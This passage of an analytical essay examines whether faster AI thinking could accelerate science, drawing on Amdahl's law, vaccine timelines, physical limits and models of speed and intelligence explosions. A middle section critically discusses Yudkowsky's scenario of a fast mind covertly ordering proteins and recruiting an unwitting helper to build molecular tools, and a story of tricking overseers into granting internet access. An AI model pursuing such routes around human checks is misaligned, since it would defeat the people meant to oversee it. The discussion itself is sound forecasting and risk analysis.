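| Checking a million separate files, at a day each | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| 1,000 years of work with a longest chain of 5 years | 9 hours | About 2 days | 5 years |

The third project is probably the most realistic, since most large undertakings combine work that can be divided among people with work that must be done in sequence. Only about 200 of a million ordinary minds could work on it efficiently. But a thousand minds running at a thousand times human speed would do nearly as well as the single fast mind for most practical purposes, and each would be far easier to cool.

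These are minimum times, and they assume that the minds coordinate perfectly. *Superintelligence 5* lists communication overhead among the main disadvantages of working in groups. If each of a million researchers wrote one 500-word page a day, a colleague reading five words a second without a break would need more than three years to read one day's output. In a group of a thousand, reading a day's output would take 28 hours, so members could almost keep up. A lone fast mind has no colleagues to read, but it has a similar problem with its own notes. At a page per subjective day, it would fill a million pages in one calendar day and remember only a fraction of them.

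Language models show the same difference between work that can be divided and work that can't. A model can spend a given number of tokens on one long chain of reasoning, or on many short ones with a majority vote on the answer. On maths tests the short chains often do better. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, small models with 16,000 tokens were about 22 per cent more accurate when they split them among parallel attempts than when they were repeatedly prompted to think further. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025), a set of parallel answers was much more likely to include a correct one than up to 40 rounds of self-revision using the same number of tokens.

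These tests favour parallel work partly because the models revise themselves badly. When each step of a task depends on the one before, serial work does better. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Let Me Think!* with problems about whether a path connects points in a network. Solving them requires following the links, with each step starting where the last one ended. The team proved that for some networks it takes exponentially many short chains of reasoning to match one long one, and confirmed the long chain's advantage in experiments. A chain that stops too early yields only a guess, and voting among guesses adds little information.

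*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar pattern in long runs of simple steps. At each turn, the model Gemma 3 either reasoned before answering or gave several immediate answers, which used the same number of tokens in total and were decided by majority vote. Reasoning helped far more than voting, which helped slightly.

### The penalty for parallel work

Economic models of research often assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress. One common form makes the rate proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is between zero and one. At λ = 1, researchers never get in one another's way. At λ = 0.5, a hundred researchers make progress only ten times as fast as one.

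Speeding researchers up carries no such penalty, provided that everything they depend on speeds up too. A laboratory that runs S times faster makes the same discoveries, and duplicates the same experiments, in 1/S of the time, so the rate of progress becomes S × N^λ. The next table gives that rate for the three arrangements, as a multiple of one ordinary researcher's rate.

| λ | One mind at 1,000,000× | 1,000 minds at 1,000× | 1,000,000 minds at 1× |
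|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.83 | 1,000,000 | 316,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 |

The middle value of λ comes from chess, where programmers have measured the penalty directly. Stockfish can divide its search among many threads, which run side by side and share a table of results. In games of a minute a side, eight threads gained 179 Elo points over a single thread, while a single thread given eight times as long gained 218. In faster games, a single thread given eight times as long beat eight threads by 66 points. According to *Useful data*, a 64-thread search must examine about twice as many positions as a single thread to play equally well, so 64 threads give a speedup of about 32, and λ = 0.83. The penalty shrinks in longer games, and the project's extrapolations suggest that more than 300 threads could work at 80 per cent efficiency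 or better in major tournaments. The table extends the 64-thread result to a million minds only as an illustration.

λ is much harder to estimate for human science. The commenter on *Superintelligence 5* who counted significant advances said that their total did not depend on the number of scientists at all, which would put λ near zero. He argued that researchers mostly read what others already cite, so most additional work goes unnoticed. As an example of duplication, he described several groups racing to find the structure of DNA. He thought any of them with the right tools would have found it within months, so the work of all but the winner added little.

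Another commenter thought it very doubtful that science would move just as fast if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. The doubt is reasonable. Harder problems could also explain the fall in output per scientist, so the earlier commenter's count doesn't justify a λ of zero.

Copies of an AI system might suffer a smaller penalty than people do. A human team spends years training each new member, whereas a new copy starts with everything the original knew. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom's list of digital advantages also includes shared memories, for at least some kinds of AI, and shared goals, because the minds are duplicates. Copies would also understand each other's notes easily because they have the same habits of thought.

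Those same habits cause copies to make the same mistakes. Suppose that n advisers each estimate some quantity, and that the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ (rho). The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent advisers:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between advisers' errors (ρ) is 0.1, a thousand advisers are worth 9.9 independent ones and a million are worth ten. Adding more copies would barely improve the estimate, and ten advisers whose training differed enough to make their errors independent could match it. Running one mind faster doesn't remove the problem, because someone who checks their own reasoning a thousand times may overlook the same error every time.

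### When speed can replace numbers or quality

When work divides easily into parts, running a system faster and running more copies of it help about equally, and more copies are usually cheaper today because chips can serve many users at once. Only speed helps with a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. More copies are better when the work needs different kinds of knowledge or has to be done in many places at once.

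Replacing quality with speed works only if the mind has some chance of success. Say that one attempt at a problem takes time t at human speed and succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, a mind running S times faster needs, on average,

time = t / (p × S)

A mathematician with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof each month would need 83 years on average. At 10,000 times human speed, the same mathematician would need about three days and would look like a genius to everyone else.

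The mathematician also has to recognise the right proof. If they accept one bad proof in a hundred, they will on average accept about ten bad ones before they find the good one. A computer that checks proofs line by line would solve this, and thorough tests do much the same for programs. No such check exists for a military strategy or a theory of ethics, so a fast mind might produce many plausible answers without being able to tell which was right. The parallel-answer experiments have the same weakness when they count a success if at least one of the answers is correct.

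Tools and better methods can raise p, as decades of work on chess programs have shown, so a mind that can improve its methods may eventually solve problems it could not have solved by repeating its first approach. But if p is zero and the mind has no way to raise it, no value of S helps, which is presumably the case for Vinge's dog. Nobody knows which unsolved problems are like that for people, because no one has ever had a thousand years to work on one.

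## What speed cannot shorten

A scientist with a thousand years to work on a disease would spend much of that time waiting for cells to grow, parcels to arrive and patients to get better or worse. Faster thought shortens only the thinking:

total time = thinking / S + waiting

This is Amdahl's law, with waiting measured in days instead of as a share of the project. Even a millionfold speedup in thinking makes a project at most 100 times faster if waiting takes up 1 per cent of it, and only twice as fast if waiting takes up half. The overall speedup therefore depends largely on how long the waits are and whether good enough thinking can shorten them.

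### A vaccine in 342 days

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a good example because it was designed so quickly. According to the company's timeline, Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the vaccine's design two days later. US regulators authorised it for emergency use on 18 December, about eleven months after that.

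| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking the first doses, getting permission to test them | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the application | 27 July–30 November | 126 |
| Regulators' review | 30 November–18 December | 18 |

A millionfold speedup of the design work alone would have saved two days out of 342. Planning trials, writing applications and studying results also took thought. If the whole review and half of the 63 days before the first injection are counted as thinking too, removing all of it would still leave 290 days, so the vaccine would have arrived only 1.2 times as fast.

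The large trial also had to last at least about 88 days, because participants received two injections 28 days apart and the regulators required a median of two months' observation after the second. If every other step had taken no time, the project would have gone 3.9 times as fast.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what powerful AI could do for the world, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei says the mRNA vaccines took nine months to approve, which is the time from the first injection of Moderna's vaccine to its authorisation. He thinks about two months would have been enough. That is less than 88 days, so it would have required different rules or a different dosing schedule as well as faster work.

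He also explains why most drugs take far longer. Much of the delay comes from having to measure carefully whether a drug with a small effect works at all. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. A mind that designed better drugs would therefore shorten their trials too. The simple formula leaves this out because it treats waiting time as fixed. It also leaves out the years of research on mRNA and coronaviruses that made a two-day design possible, and a fast mind might have saved far more time on that research.

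### Where the waiting comes from

Even short waits become very long for a mind running at high speed. The vaccine batch in the table below is Moderna's first, which the company finished 25 days after settling the design.

| Kind of waiting | Example | Wall-clock time | Subjective wait at S = 100 | At S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Fast-growing bacteria double in number | 20 minutes | 33 hours | 38 years |
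| Human replies | Someone answers an email | 1 hour | 4 days | 114 years |
| Transport | A parcel travels overnight | 12 hours | 50 days | 1,400 years |
| Legal procedure | Regulators review Moderna's application | 18 days | 4.9 years | 49,000 years |
| Manufacture | Moderna makes its first batch | 25 days | 6.8 years | 68,000 years |
| Experiments | An animal study runs for three months | 3 months | 25 years | 250,000 years |

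Some of these waits are easier to shorten than others. Regulators could hire more reviewers, and a fast mind could avoid waiting for human replies by dealing with other fast minds. Bacterial growth is harder to speed up, because bacteria already double about as quickly as their chemistry allows.

Waiting also affects work that seems purely mental. Sandberg notes that the time testers need to find software faults is proportional to the average time between failures. A faster computer reveals faults sooner if the program runs by itself, but not if they appear only when a customer does something unusual, about once a month.

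### Fast sensors and slow arms

Faster instruments would shorten some waits, but Sandberg describes two limits on them. One is that a faster sensor collects less energy per reading, which makes its readings noisier. If a source delivers I units of energy a second to a sensor that takes f readings a second, each reading receives I/f. Photons arrive at random, so the number counted varies by about its square root. If a camera pixel collects 10,000 photons in a hundredth of a second, that variation is about 100 photons, or 1 per cent. A camera a thousand times faster would collect ten photons per reading, with an error of 32 per cent. One a million times faster would detect a photon in only about one reading in a hundred. A brighter lamp would help, but the heat from a million times as much light would destroy most biological specimens.

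The other limit concerns actuators, the motors and arms that act on the world. A command must cross the machine and a signal must return, which takes 2L/v seconds for a machine of length L and signal speed v. A processor with clock rate f completes 2Lf/v cycles in that time. (Sandberg's paper divides by f, which must be a slip, because a faster processor completes more cycles while it waits.) With a one-metre robot arm and signals travelling at 200,000 kilometres a second, a one-gigahertz processor waits ten cycles. But the arm may take a tenth of a second to move, which is 100 million cycles for that processor and 28 hours for a mind running at a million times human speed.

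Moving the arm faster takes a great deal of energy. To carry a mass m over a distance d in time t, speeding up steadily for the first half and slowing down for the second, the arm has to reach a speed of 2d/t. At that speed the mass has a kinetic energy of

2 × m × d² / t²

so doing the job ten times faster takes a hundred times the energy. Moving one kilogram by one metre in a second takes two joules. In a thousandth of a second, it takes two million joules, about the energy in half a kilogram of TNT. In a millionth of a second, it takes as much as a small nuclear bomb releases, roughly half a kiloton. Brakes could recover some of the energy, but the arm would break long before it reached such speeds.

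Small machines largely avoid this problem because the formula also contains d². A part that moves 100 nanometres in 100 nanoseconds averages only a metre a second. This is why proposals for giving a fast mind equally fast tools usually involve tools the size of molecules.

### Rapid infrastructure

Yudkowsky (2008) made the best-known proposal of this kind. He accepted that a fast mind would have to start with slow human tools, but argued that it would first try to replace them with "rapid infrastructure", tools that act on a large scale and on the mind's own timescale. Once it had them, events would happen at the mind's speed instead of ours.

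His example is a mind that works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made proteins by post and has someone combine them into simple molecular tools, which then build better tools. He guesses that this would take about a week, or 19,500 subjective years at a million times human speed. He offers it as one imaginable route and adds that a mind with that much time to think might find a better one. The scenario depends on at least six assumptions.

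| Assumption | Standing |
|---|---|
| The mind runs about a million times faster than a person | Known physics permits it, but nobody has built such a machine |
| Calculation alone can produce proteins that work as machine parts | Disputed; programs now predict the shapes of most natural proteins well |
| Suppliers deliver within days and nobody stops the order | Fast delivery is realistic; the rest depends on how well suppliers check orders |
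| Someone does the physical work without asking too many questions | Plausible, though nobody can guarantee it |
| Almost every stage works at the first or second attempt | Disputed |
| Molecular tools can build almost anything, including more of themselves | Disputed |

The last assumption is disputed. In *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), Drexler and the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley famously debated whether molecular assemblers could exist. Smalley argued that mechanical "fingers" could not place atoms one by one, because they would be too fat and would stick to the atoms. Drexler answered that his design had no such fingers, and that living cells already build proteins with molecular machinery. In 2008, the physicist Richard Jones published a critical article. Freitas and Merkle (2008) replied in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*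 that several of his objections were well-known research challenges, "not showstoppers". Nobody has yet built an assembler or proved that one is impossible.

The assumption about proteins looks stronger than it did in 2008. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) suggests that if thought alone could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020, and no such technology has followed. This is only weak evidence against him, because a mind at a million times human speed would do six years of one person's work in about three minutes. But AlphaFold relied on experiments as well as thought, since DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century.

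The assumption about early success seems the weakest. If each order takes three days to arrive, a week leaves time for only two attempts, and human engineers rarely get an entirely new kind of machine to work on the second. Yudkowsky's broader argument could still hold even if the work took a hundred weeks instead of one, since that is less than two years. But the delay would give other people much more time to notice.

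### How little data could a mind need?

A fast mind would need fewer attempts if it could learn more from each observation. Yudkowsky argues in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message* that it could. The story is set in a world where the average person is much cleverer than in ours, and stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. After a month and a half, people have received a grid of about four million bits, and ten years later a second grid arrives. They work out that the grids are pictures of a universe with different physics, and by the third picture they have a fairly good theory of that physics.

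The alien senders turn out to be dim and extremely slow. Humanity tricks them into giving it access to their internet, then builds molecular tools by much the same route as in the 2008 chapter. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity, a speedup of about 60 billion. A whole civilisation also does the work, and people of Einstein's ability are a thousand times more common in it than in the real world. The story is therefore a poor guide to what a single mind could do at only a million times human speed.

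Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, among its hypotheses by the third frame. He grants that there is a theoretical limit, since one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But a thousand ideal bits could still single out one theory among 2^1000, and a webcam picture contains millions of bits.

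A physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that most of those bits would be useless. After twenty frames of a falling apple, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. The video also contains no sign that masses attract each other, since two apples fall side by side without drifting together. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on each apple several billion times as hard. To measure the attraction between objects in a room, Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus with 160-kilogram balls, a very sensitive balance and a case that kept out draughts.

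Titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, and revealed at the end that both were computer graphics, made with software that used neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. A mind that deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky says only that the mind would be considering general relativity, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory, whereas titotal takes him to mean that it would think the theory reasonably likely. A mind can arrive at a theory by thinking, as Bernhard Riemann did when he worked out the geometry of curved space decades before Einstein needed it, but it needs the right kind of measurements to decide that the theory is true. For general relativity, those included measurements of Mercury's orbit and of the bending of starlight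 during an eclipse.

How much this matters depends on the field. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes theoretical mathematics as limited only by the speed of thought, but says that astronomers who thought twice as fast would only be more frustrated by the wait for telescope time. Amodei points out that particle physicists already have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Even the correct theory does not help much in predicting chaotic systems. If forecast errors double every day, measurements a million times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and more thinking about the old measurements doesn't extend it at all.

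### Fewer rounds, shorter rounds

Most research falls between mathematics and particle physics. It goes through rounds, in which researchers run some experiments, study the results and choose the next ones. If r rounds have to follow one another and each takes an average time τ (tau), then

waiting = r × τ

Good thinking can reduce both numbers. A fast mind could reduce r by choosing experiments that rule out more possibilities, running many at once, or replacing some with simulations. It could reduce τ by using better instruments and easier test subjects, such as cells in place of animals.

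Running experiments in parallel is especially effective. If each of 500 designs has a 1 per cent chance of working, testing them one at a time could take years, but testing them all at once gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that works in a single round. Parallel testing can't help, though, with questions that nobody knows to ask until the round is over.

Simulating molecules can take far longer than the chemistry itself. The standard method calculates their motion in steps of about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating a thousandth of a second takes 500 billion steps. At a million steps a second, that takes nearly six days, about half a billion times as long as the real process. Programs such as AlphaFold predict the result without simulating the motion, but they need many measured examples to learn from.

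*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argues that τ is already mostly thinking time. Most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, whereas nobody would leave a particle accelerator idle for eight hours. The paper concludes that most research is limited by researchers' brains rather than by equipment. The argument has some merit, but a closed laboratory isn't necessarily idle, since cultures grow in the incubator overnight. Also, a laboratory that stayed open 24 hours a day instead of eight would be only three times faster.

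According to the same paper, once equipment is the bottleneck, investment would flow into faster equipment, which nobody has had much reason to build while human brains set the pace. But building it takes time, which could still slow down a fast mind considerably. Yudkowsky suggests picturing a fast civilisation shut in a box with a slow internet connection, which it would use to get a better one as soon as it could.

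Recent work with AI in laboratories supports the distinction between thinking and waiting. In 2025, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating language-model agents, how certain pieces of DNA come to be in many different species of bacteria. They had studied this question for years. Within two days, the system ranked their unpublished answer first. It had access to an earlier paper by the team that contained part of the answer, so the result is less striking than it first appeared. The system also produced only the hypothesis in those two days, and the experiments that confirmed it had taken the team far longer.

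An automated laboratory can fit many tests into a few rounds of experiments. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to one and had it look for a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. By their account, GPT-5 cut the cost by 40 per cent after testing more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. A scientist testing one mixture a day would have needed about a century. This is a favourable case, because each test is small, quick and easy to score.

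Drugs for people still take years to develop. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, and says it had a candidate drug in about 18 months. The drug's first trial to look for benefits in patients involved 71 people and 12 weeks of treatment, but the results appeared in June 2025, nearly six years after the project began. Most of that time went on safety tests, manufacturing, permissions and finding patients, and better organisation could probably shorten several of these.

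### How much faster could biology go?

Amodei gives the most detailed estimate for a whole science. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks what would hold it back, and lists five factors:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, hardware and people all take time to respond.
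- Data may be missing, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out many shortcuts.
- Physical laws limit how fast signals travel and how densely chips can compute.

He expects these limits, except for physical laws, to constrain the AI tightly at first and less later, as it finds ways around them. For example, it might develop a test on cells that replaces one on animals, or help improve the clinical trial system.

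He estimates that powerful AI would give us the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He reasons that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress. These are mostly tools, such as CRISPR gene editing, and he thinks enough talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. As evidence, he notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and that many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool.

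The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because some of the 25 years were spent waiting for data. Researchers recognised CRISPR as a defence against viruses in 2005, when they found that parts of it matched the DNA of known viruses. They could find these matches only because they had enough viral DNA to compare by then.

Speeding up individual projects is unlikely to produce Amodei's tenfold gain on its own. By Amdahl's law, waiting would have to take up less than a tenth of the time spent on biological research, but the two fixed waits alone took up a quarter of the vaccine project. Most of the gain would have to come from running many projects at once. Amodei expects this because he thinks most of the important discoveries do not depend on one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar figure for technology in general, arguing that AI could drive a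 century of progress in a few years.

Amodei is "very skeptical" that a century of progress could fit into one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed on the first attempt. Suppose the longest chain of discoveries in a century of biology has 20 steps, each depending on the one before. Ten years would allow six months for each step, but one year would allow only 18 days, which is less time than Moderna took to make its first batch of vaccine.

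Yet he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, an average of at least a century a year. The two views are consistent only if most of that progress came late in the period, after better tools had made each round of experiments much shorter.

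## Faster researchers building faster machines

Unlike researchers who study biology, AIs that design computers might think faster because of their work, since they could run on the machines they had designed. The result would be a speed explosion, a feedback loop in which faster researchers build faster computers and then run even faster on them.

### Four years to infinity

Yudkowsky posted a very short version of the argument in November 1996, under the subject line *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, to a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology. At the time, computing speed was doubling about every two years, with designers who thought at human speed. Suppose that equally good AI researchers take over and run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years of work take one calendar year, the following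 two take six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The sum of these terms never exceeds four years, so on these assumptions speed exceeds any finite value within that time. Most of the increase comes at the end. After ten doublings the researchers are about a thousand times faster than people, with 34 hours left. The twentieth doubling, which makes them more than a million times faster, comes two minutes before the end. If they moved to better hardware continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, the end would come after 2/ln 2 ≈ 2.9 years.

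Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the argument to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of machine learning. But the equations that Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote down describe a growing number of researchers, not faster ones. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, machines included, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys:

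dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff set A so that a community of the original size would halve the cost of computing every four years. For any positive R, the community's size, c, becomes infinite at a finite time. This takes about four and a half years if the first year's budget buys as many artificial researchers as there are human ones, and about 21 and a half years with a hundredth of that budget. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid, but he thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold within about 11 years once machines matched it.

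His version fits recent hardware better than Yudkowsky's. Processor clocks have sped up only modestly since about 2005, while the number of circuits working in parallel has grown enormously, so better chips have mostly allowed more work at once. More researchers would face the penalty for parallel work, although Solomonoff suspected that one large machine would avoid it because its parts could share all their information.

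Chalmers separates the speed explosion from the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design one better than itself, and so on. Either explosion could happen without the other. Chalmers also combines them, with each generation twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. He grants that physics would stop the series, but expects both speed and intelligence to go far beyond the human level first. The series doesn't have to be infinite to have a large effect, since twenty generations would make the machines about a million times faster and 6.7 times as intelligent, if intelligence can be multiplied like that.

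### Harder doublings and slow factories

Yudkowsky was replying to Hanson, who had suggested that the task might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky answered that growing speed would outrun any task, however its difficulty increased. The arithmetic doesn't support him. If each doubling takes g times as much work as the one before, the total is

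4 / (2 − g) years

as long as g is less than two. When g equals two, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed and every doubling takes two years. When g is greater than two, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Building factories also changes the sum. If f of the original two years were spent building and equipping plants, which faster thought does not speed up, the first twenty doublings take 4 + 18f years.

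| Assumption | First four doublings (years) | Time to a millionfold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| Each doubling needs 1.5 times the work of the last | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 8 years |
| Each needs twice the work | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 40 years |
| Each needs 2.5 times the work | 2, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | 690 years |
| Factories take a fixed 6 months | 2, 1.25, 0.9, 0.7 | 13 years |
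| Factories take a fixed year | 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.1 | 22 years |

With any fixed delay f in each doubling, speed still grows but never becomes infinite, because no doubling can take less than f. By the tenth doubling, researchers would spend almost all their time waiting.

The history of chips suggests that difficulty alone wouldn't prevent a speed explosion, though construction time is a stronger objection. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping chip density doubling took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Over roughly 21 doublings, that is about 15 per cent more work each time, which would lengthen Yudkowsky's four years to 4.7.

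The premise that a doubling takes two subjective years is also doubtful. Hanson asked Yudkowsky for an argument for it. In the same thread, William Kitchen pointed out that computers were already helping to design computers, through programs that laid out circuits and simulated them. The number of designers had also grown. The two-year doubling time therefore already included some of the feedback that Yudkowsky wanted to add. Kitchen thought intelligent machines might shorten the doubling time, but he did not expect them to make it shrink repeatedly.

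### Software without factories

Better software can also speed up AI researchers without a new factory. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this route because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once. Its 22 authors include scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which are trying to automate their own research.

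They write the rate of progress in software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the amount of research labour, λ again says how much extra labour helps, and β says how fast new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software gets more research out of the same chips. Progress then accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than one. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated r from the history of three fields of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of the fields the 90 per cent range includes values below one.

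Chan and colleagues average these results, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, and get a modern version of Yudkowsky's sum. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After 17 months progress is ten times as fast as it is today, so a year's worth at today's pace takes five weeks. Software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, though they say the equations break down well before that.

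The value of λ is strange, because anything above one means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. But this matters little, since if we lower λ to one and keep r the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. A bigger problem is that the data come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Estimates of r may include gains that came from larger computers rather than better software, and r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

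The workforce in this model is very large, but the individual researchers need not be fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI takes no more compute to run than today's models.

Software research has its own fixed delays. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every doubling had to wait for a three-month run, progress could be at most 1.5 times as fast as it is now. Companies can partly avoid this by improving a finished model or by putting several discoveries into one run.

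People may also remain a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) separates two benefits of better AI: more research from each chip, and fewer tasks that only humans can do. The tasks in its model complement one another, so those that only people could do would still hold up research, even with a huge supply of AI labour. By design, the analysis leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which is the most disputed bottleneck.

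### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and thinking a hundred times faster does not give them a hundred times as many chips. How much this holds them back depends on how easily thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is high, a laboratory can make up for scarce computing power with more thought. When it is near zero, extra thought is nearly useless without extra computing power.

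Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for combining the two. With equal weights, it is

research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is computing power and L is labour. Both start at one, as does research effort. Suppose AI then multiplies labour by a hundred, or by a million, while computing power stays the same.

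| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 1,000,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 320,000 |

At σ = 0.5, a hundred times as much thinking less than doubles the research effort, and a million times as much adds almost nothing more. An explosion is then possible only if ideas get easier to find so fast that human researchers alone would have caused one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

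Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ by checking whether OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought more computing power per employee as chips became cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. This gave σ = 2.58, which would easily allow an intelligence explosion. But an experiment at the scale of the newest models needs more chips every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted these frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they got σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, so they read it as roughly zero.

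Neither figure deserves much confidence. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate can't reflect changes in one of its two inputs. The assumed ratio also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that in 2024 only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing went on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments. A different constant ratio would leave the estimates of σ unchanged, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio was constant.

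The best reason to think σ is high is that researchers can often learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues, who include Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, argue that AI could get better at predicting large-scale results from small runs, run experiments with less compute, or find improvements that need no experiments. But some of the most valuable ideas are only clearly useful at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. A fast researcher who tested it only on a small model could easily have dismissed it.

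Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. But if σ is low, research can't speed up much faster than that stock grows, so chip production again limits the pace of research.

### Speed in two scenarios

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes a strong bottleneck of this kind. In March 2027, a fictional American company runs 200,000 copies of a model, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but its algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. By September, it has 300,000 copies of a successor that is better at AI research than any person and thinks at about 50 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is then 50 times as fast, limited mainly by a shortage of computing power for experiments.

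Labour grows tenfold between the two dates, from the equivalent of 1.5 million people to 15 million, but its effect on progress grows more than twelvefold. The scenario therefore depends on better researchers as well as faster ones. Today's models can reach fifty times human speed in plain writing, but this is far above the 0.6 to 3 times human speed estimated earlier for one AI workflow on a large software project.

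William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse rely much less on speed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They project that total AI research effort could grow roughly 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by a few per cent. Most of the AI growth comes from running more copies of AI systems, so the century of progress they describe could fit within a decade even if no single AI thought much faster than a person. This requires chip supply and software efficiency to keep growing quickly.

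### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Measurements from 2026 vary widely depending on what is counted. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small model, and the company reported a speedup of about 52 times. It also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that staff using Claude Mythos Preview estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold. Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its overall progress that it could attribute to AI.

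These results are compatible. The figure of 52 measures how much faster the program ran, not how fast Claude worked or how much faster research went. Amdahl's law explains much of the remaining difference. Even if the fourfold gain is real, applying it to two-thirds of a project's work would only double the project's pace.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect called a growth spurt. AI may rapidly improve the parts of model training that are easy to check, then stall on the others. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power and AI cuts the amount one of them needs by a factor of 52, the total needed falls by a factor of just under two.

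The paper also estimates how close AI research is to an acceleration that would sustain itself without extra people or chips. It measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. Historically, doubling research effort has roughly doubled efficiency, so the acceleration sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort. For that to happen, each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

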